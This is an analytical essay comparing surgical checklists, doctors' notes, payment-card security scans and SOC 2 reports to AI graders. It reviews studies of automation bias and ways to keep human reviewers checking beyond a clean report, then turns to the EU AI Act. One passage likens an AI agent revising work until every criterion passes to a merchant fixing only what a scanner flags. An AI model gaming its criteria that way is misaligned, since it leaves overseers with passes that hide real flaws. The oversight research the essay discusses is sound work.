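A checklist might still save lives when the team skips half the items. In an early study, Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted the WHO checklist, and found statistically significant falls in deaths and complications. But Biffl and colleagues point out that five of the eight hospitals showed no significant improvement individually. The starting rates of death and complications were also higher than American hospitals report, which left more room to improve.

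Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 Ontario hospitals over three months before and three months after they adopted the checklist. The hospitals reported near-universal use, but deaths and complications didn't fall.

One possible explanation is that the checklist does little in hospitals that are already fairly safe. Another is that the hospitals may not really have been using it. Critics summarised by Møller and colleagues favour the second explanation. They objected that Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, that staff had received written material but no formal training, that the health ministry had imposed the checklist, and that three months was a short time. The Copenhagen results make the criticism of self-reported figures more plausible.

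If every success counts in favour of the checklist and every failure is put down to poor use, no result could count against it. Researchers need to show separately that patients do better when teams actually complete the checklist. Biffl and colleagues argue that without controlled studies showing this, the favourable results could just as easily be due to something else, such as staff taking more care because they knew researchers were watching.

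A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012) appears to link completed checklists to a lower risk of death. Bekos and colleagues quote its main result, which is that the odds that a patient died were 56% lower when staff had completed the checklist than before it was introduced (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70). The odds were about the same as before when staff had completed only part of the checklist (1.09, 0.78 to 1.52) or none of it (1.16, 0.86 to 1.56).

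Van Klei and colleagues also found that compliance was poor in urgent operations and with sicker patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Finishing the list may therefore protect patients much less than this result suggests.

Suppose the checklist has no effect. A hospital performs 8,000 routine operations with a death rate of 1% and 2,000 urgent ones with a death rate of 6%, so 200 of its 10,000 patients die, or 2%. Teams complete the list in half of the routine operations and a tenth of the urgent ones. Of the 4,200 patients with a completed list, 52 die, or 1.2%. Of the other 5,800 patients, 148 die, or 2.6%. The checklist appears to save lives because teams completed it more often in the lower-risk operations.

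Statistical adjustment can remove some of this effect, but only as far as the records show how ill each patient was. Deaths can also cause incomplete forms, because a patient who dies during the operation never reaches the sign-out. The Copenhagen ticks are another reason for caution if "completed" means only that the form was filled in.

This kind of confounding doesn't explain everything, though. It shifts deaths from one group to the other without changing the total, but according to Biffl and colleagues, total mortality in the Dutch study fell significantly after adjustment for the mix of cases. Some other change during the same period could have contributed to that fall. In the WHO's Safe Surgery Saves Lives programme, compliance improved in urgent operations too, and complications after urgent surgery fell. A review that combined the early studies called the evidence "highly suggestive"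 of a benefit but not definitive. Some benefit seems more likely than none, but the 56% probably exaggerates it.

When answers with clean reports lead to fewer complaints, the AI grader may be good at finding errors, or the questions may have been easy. Easy questions produce both clean reports and satisfied customers, so even a useless grader could show this pattern. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator would have to compare answers to questions of similar difficulty, or plant errors and check whether the grader finds them.

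### What emergency doctors wrote and what they did

Doctors' notes in American emergency departments look even more like itemised reports. They list the symptoms the doctor asked about and the parts of the body he or she examined, under headings such as heart or skin, with a short finding for each. Since 1995, federal health insurance rules have tied payment to what these notes contain, and electronic records let doctors insert ready-made text.

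Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, had observers follow trainee doctors at two hospitals and record their conversations with patients. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and only afterwards revealed that it would compare their notes with their actions. Three of the 12 doctors then withdrew, leaving nine doctors and 180 patients.

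A typical note covered the symptoms of all 14 body systems, but the recording supported only five. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 entries about symptoms, or 38.5%. Much of the difference came from one stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers treated as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the entries.

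The observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examination entries that they could have verified. For example, they could verify "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored", which a doctor can notice from across the room. About one in six examination entries contained nothing that an observer could verify.

The unconfirmed examinations were mostly the ones that had little to do with why the patient had come.

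| Reason for the visit | Ear, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 unconfirmed (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

The doctors nearly always examined the part of the body that the patient complained about, so the overall figure of 53.2% makes the notes look more dangerous than they probably were. In effect, the doctors padded the notes with normal findings for everything else. If a patient complained about their abdomen, a later reader would see "normal" for both the abdomen and the throat, and couldn't tell that the abdomen entry is good evidence while the throat entry is close to worthless. If the throat turns out to matter, the reader may dismiss it because of an examination that never took place.

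A reader of an AI grader's table has a similar difficulty, because the lines don't show which verdicts the grader reached by checking. The cause here is partly financial, though, whereas an AI grader earns nothing by adding lines.

Errors by the observers could account for some of the gap. Ten of the 12 were undergraduates, who might have overlooked a quick examination that a doctor would have recognised, and observers could have missed contact with patients when away from the doctor. But pairs of observers agreed on 96.8% of what they recorded, and missed examinations wouldn't explain why the entries were so much more accurate for the relevant part of the body. The researchers also gave the doctors the benefit of the doubt when classifying symptoms.

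The notes were about equally accurate with and without a scribe, an assistant who writes the note during the visit. That comparison is weak because all the visits with a scribe were at one of the two hospitals. A study of nine trainees from one programme also can't show how common the problem is among doctors in general.

### A web shop with 35 planted flaws

The parallel with AI graders is only partial, because people filled in all of the forms above, often while looking after a patient. Staff tick a box on a surgical checklist to record that somebody did something, rather than to judge, as a grader does, whether the work has some quality. A patient can still be safe when a nurse ticks a box for a check that nobody made. Payment-card scanning is a closer match, because software does the checking and produces the report.

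Businesses that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which divides 12 requirements into 79 more detailed items. Every three months, an outside firm scans a merchant's website from the internet, and the merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own practices. Only large merchants also face an on-site audit.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working web shop with 35 security flaws. A remote scan should be able to test for 29 of them, and the rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before certification. The researchers ordered scans from six firms, four of them on the industry's list of approved vendors. After each scan they fixed only what the firm insisted on, then had the shop scanned again. A merchant in a hurry would presumably do the same, and so does an AI agent that revises its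 work until every criterion passes.

All six firms certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The table gives the results for the 29 flaws that a scan could detect.

| Scanner | Price | Found in the first scan | Left when certified | Left although found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
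| 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

(Fixing one flaw sometimes removed another that the scanner had missed.)

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanners 1 and 4 gave the same results because the firm behind Scanner 4 used the equipment of the firm behind Scanner 1, and it charged about a sixth of the price. A merchant who bought both to get a second opinion would have paid $3,490 a year for the same results twice.

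The shop got its certificates for three reasons, and each has a counterpart in AI grading. The first is that the scanners missed errors they were supposed to catch. The shop's own software had eight flaws, including two that would let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. Scanner 2 found two of the eight, but neither of the login flaws, and the other scanners found none. No scanner reported that the shop accepted customers' passwords over an unencrypted connection. The shop's log shows between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scan, so even extensive checking can produce a wrong pass.

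The second reason is that some scanners found serious flaws and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the official guidelines. Only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix, while the others listed the problem as minor or informational. The same thing happens when a rubric lets work pass despite a fatal failure. A merchant who looked only for the certificate would have missed the warning in the full report.

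The third reason is that a scan from outside cannot detect how a shop stores its data. Six of the 35 flaws concerned storage. For example, the shop kept the security codes from customers' cards and saved full card numbers without encryption. The rules leave storage to the merchant's questionnaire, so even a perfect scanner would have certified a shop that had only these six flaws.

Scanner 2, the strictest, also wrongly reported the shop's handling of currency choice as a flaw in the database, and the researchers had to change sound code to get the certificate.

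These results come from one artificial shop and five distinct scanning systems. The researchers chose the firms partly for affordability, so they aren't a random sample of the industry. The scans date from 2019 or earlier, and the scanners may have improved since. The researchers knew exactly which faults the shop had, so the experiment does establish that a shop could get a valid certificate from approved firms with most of its faults unfixed.

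To see whether real shops had such faults, Rahaman and colleagues ran a gentler scan of 1,203 websites that took card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of the sites, was a failure to check that scripts from other websites hadn't changed, which an attacker would need some effort to exploit. More serious faults were much rarer. About 14% of the sites allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, and 9% ran outdated remote-access software with known weaknesses. The researchers also assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the sites had passed a certification scan, and some flaws could have appeared after a site's last scan.

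### A breach and a disputed set of reports

According to Rahaman and colleagues, the American retailer Target leaked details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 because of insecure practices within its internal networks, although it had been marked as compliant with the card industry's standard.

The case shows that a company can pass and still lose a huge amount of its customers' data, but not how often that happens or whether certification makes a breach less likely. To find out, a researcher would need breach rates for certified and uncertified companies of similar size. News reports are a bad substitute because they cover breaches at certified companies but usually leave out attacks that the companies' precautions stopped.

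A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which companies use to show customers that they have proper controls over security, availability and privacy. A writer using the name Deepdelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of producing fraudulent reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says the writer compared allegedly leaked reports and noted that they all used identical wording about how well a certain security procedure worked.

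Delve disputed much of this in a blog post on 20 March 2026. It said most modern compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so some overlap between reports is expected. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising their own material.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on the affair, treats the allegations as unresolved. It says such practices are probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are. It also argues that many readers of SOC 2 reports make things too easy for a careless or dishonest supplier. They may accept a report without asking which systems it covers or when the testing took place, or assume that it describes the company's current security. The commentary suggests that readers should be curious rather than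 reassured when they see "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations.

Both Delve's explanation and the accusation against it would account for identical sentences. Reports would share wording if many companies had the same sound procedure, or if somebody had pasted in a paragraph without testing anything. A customer with a single report can't tell which happened, or even see that the wording is standard. An office that uses an AI grader has all the reports, so it can look for reasons that recur word for word on very different pieces of work.

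## Tested ways to keep reviewers looking beyond the report

Searching a stack of reports for stock phrases may expose a careless grader, but it doesn't get anyone to read the work. Two remedies already discussed are showing reviewers evidence without verdicts and checking an answer's claims against outside sources. Researchers have tested some others on people, with mixed results, but several of the most obvious seem to be untested.

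### Deciding before seeing the verdicts

Once a reviewer has seen six passes, she can't easily judge the work as if she hadn't. The simplest remedy is for her to read the work and record whether she would accept it and what worries her before she opens the report.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick judgement and push people to think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

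| Design | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did far better on the same meals. Forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy. The published averages imply that it lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

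The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study supports forcing in general more than it supports having people decide first. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction would probably choose a less effective one.

Other evidence also weighs against showing the verdict first. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment before confirming or changing it usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 health-care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the task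 to the other.

A trial with doctors was less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group gave their own diagnoses and next steps before seeing the model's, and scored 75% alone and 82% afterwards. The other group saw the model's opinion first and scored 85%. The three-point gap between 82% and 85% could be chance, but the group that saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

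Deciding first may still prevent over-reliance despite this result. The model alone scored 87%, so doctors usually gained by following it. An average score doesn't show how each group did on the cases the model got wrong, which are the ones a reviewer with a clean report needs to find.

Deciding first added little time for the doctors. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the model first and 688 with the doctor first. The doctor-first average rose to 723 when the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded. The extra time would be much greater in an office where reviewers now read only the table, because they would have to start reading the work.

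In the trial, the doctor's answer also appeared to influence the model's supposedly independent opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found all three of the doctor's diagnoses in the model's opinion 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had. An office should therefore hide the reviewer's first judgement from the grader, or their agreement will be weak evidence that the judgement is right.

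Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a person who agrees with an AI hasn't necessarily relied on it, since they may have reached the same view alone. Recording the reviewer's first judgement also lets an office count how often a report changes a reviewer's mind and check whether the change was for the better.

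### Questions that interrupt the reviewer

It takes less effort to ask the reviewer a question before she can approve the work, such as "What else could be wrong that the report doesn't mention?" Researchers don't seem to have tested this question with an itemised report, but they have tested similar ones.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both.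 A control group only clicked "Proceed".

People given the assumption question accepted faulty work significantly less often than people given the what-if question. The control group fell in between, and neither group differed significantly from it, so the paper's conclusion that the assumption question reduced over-reliance is stronger than this comparison supports. People thought the what-if question was more helpful.

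A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. It gives people with the assumption question much lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. But compared with the raw figures, it also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better, rather than worse, on the tasks with errors. Accidentally counting mistakes as successes would produce this pattern. If that happened, people with the assumption question did do better than the control group.

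The wider evidence is mixed too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that made people reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers who most need the help.

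A question can also become one more box to tick, and a reviewer who types "nothing" forty times a day isn't looking beyond the report. To test whether a question widens the search or only redirects it, a researcher could borrow the design of *Is That Clear?*, which studies questions that a model asks before it answers. In that design, one planted error concerns something a question raised, and another concerns something no question mentioned.

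### Planted errors in the review queue

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory offers an explanation. When errors are rare, a sensible reviewer wants stronger evidence before she objects, just as she does after a clean report. The reviewer in the earlier example rejects 70% of flawed work and 20% of sound work when a fifth of the work is flawed. If only 5% were flawed, the odds of an error would fall from 1:4 to 1:19, and she should raise her decision threshold by ln(4.75) ÷ 1.37, or 1.14. She would then miss 73% of flawed work instead of 30%, although she would be just as good at telling flawed work from sound.

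Airports try to keep screeners from missing rare threats by projecting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The false images make threats less rare, and screeners learn at once whether they caught one. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) tested a related idea in the laboratory and found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. This evidence comes from searching pictures, and reading a medical answer may be different.

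In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) make an untested proposal for monitoring people who check a language model's labels. An office would slip in some labels that it had deliberately reversed and reward people who caught them. It would know that reviewers who let them through were rubber-stamping.

Reversing some of the verdicts would test only whether reviewers check what is in the table. To test whether they look beyond it, the office would have to plant an error that no criterion covers, such as a dose ten times too high, and attach a report showing a pass on every criterion.

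The office would have to plant many errors to change a reviewer's threshold. If 5% of the work is flawed, it would have to add about 19 flawed pieces to every 100 real ones to raise the share of flawed work to 20%. If the reviewer's threshold then returned to its old level, she would again reject a fifth of the sound work.

Measuring attention takes fewer planted errors. If a team catches 42 of 60, its estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The office must also record every planted error and make sure none reaches a customer.

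### Changes to the report

Redesigning the table would take much less work than any of these measures, but nobody seems to have tested the following changes on people who review graded work.

A report could state what the grader didn't check, but general disclaimers don't look promising. The students with the shortened fault trees knew that the named branches were incomplete, and Jain and colleagues' participants saw repeated warnings that the assistant could be wrong. A specific statement, such as "No criterion concerns the dose", should work better because it names what is missing, but it can only cover omissions that somebody has thought of.

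A "cannot assess" verdict like Autorubric's does the same for a single line. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, so reviewers may well notice such a verdict. The total should show it too, because "5 of 5 assessed criteria met, 1 not assessed" is harder to misread than "100%". But reviewers may learn to skip the verdict if it appears too often.

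The report could also list fatal failures separately from the total. That would have helped the merchants in the payment-card study, whose scanners recorded an exposed database as a minor finding. But it might make a clean report more misleading, because readers could take "Fatal failures: none" to mean that the work has no fatal failures, when it covers only the failures on the list. "None of the 3 listed fatal failures found" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

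### Rereading a random sample

An office can also measure how often its clean reports are wrong by giving expert readers a random sample of the work that passed, without the reports. It should mix in some work that failed so that the readers can't assume everything is fine.

If a share *r* of clean reports hide a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen clean reports include none of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When a check of *n* reports finds no serious error, the upper 95% bound on *r* is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05, or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

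If the readers find no serious error, the bound is about 1% with 300 pieces and about 3% with 100. One serious error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. A much smaller sample is enough to detect a poor grader. In the office described earlier, where 12.6% of pieces with clean reports contain a serious error, a sample of 23 has a 95% chance of including at least one such piece.

These figures assume the readers catch every serious error. If they miss 30%, finding none in 300 pieces supports an upper bound of 1.4%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 427 pieces. At 20 minutes each, reading even 300 pieces would take 100 hours.

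The bound applies to the share of clean reports that are wrong. To work out what share of serious errors the grader misses, the office also needs to know how many the grader caught. If 824 pieces passed and at most 1% of them are flawed, no more than about 8 errors got through. If the grader caught another 96, it missed at most 8 of 104, or about 8%.

One sample can't give the same assurance about every kind of work. If only 15 of the 300 pieces concerned children's medicines, and the readers found nothing wrong in those 15, the bound for that group alone would be 18%. The office would also need a new sample after changing the model or the rubric.

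According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, grading without a report is slow and tedious, and two people may interpret the same rubric differently or overlook different things. Still, Dietz and colleagues suggest that independent labels can also be compared with labels that people have merely verified, to estimate how far the model's labels sway the people who check them.

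### Experts who choose the criteria

Another way to keep human judgement independent is to ask for it before a language model grades anything, so that no verdict can sway it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that experts first decide which pieces of information matter for each request. The model then does the laborious work of searching a large number of answers for each piece.

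The method is over two decades old, but the article gives no results on whether it reduces rubber-stamping. The best evidence for the method comes from RubricBench, where graders were much more accurate with human-written criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves.

The main objection is that experts can't list every criterion in advance. The article itself cites a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade and that some criteria depend on the outputs they see. Random rereading could uncover some criteria the experts missed.

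Dietz and colleagues warn that if a language model can guess the experts' points, the system that writes the answers can aim for them, and the grades are then no longer an independent check. The method also doesn't require anyone to read the finished answer.

### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

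The reference is in Article 14, which concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and some systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An AI grader that marks students' exams could be high-risk, while one that checks a shop's chatbot probably wouldn't be.

Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), a provider must enable those people "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

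These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Awareness alone is a weak remedy, for the same reason that general disclaimers are. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, when the deployer should at least share that duty, if not bear it instead. The bias occurs where people use the system, and its causes include their motivation and working conditions as well as the software's design. A provider might comply by adding clear warnings and training material, while a deployer leaves reviewers too little time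 to read the work.

They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of awareness of it.

Either rule would be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias had distorted a decision, a regulator would need to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. Planted errors would provide some cases with known answers, but the Act doesn't require deployers to use them.
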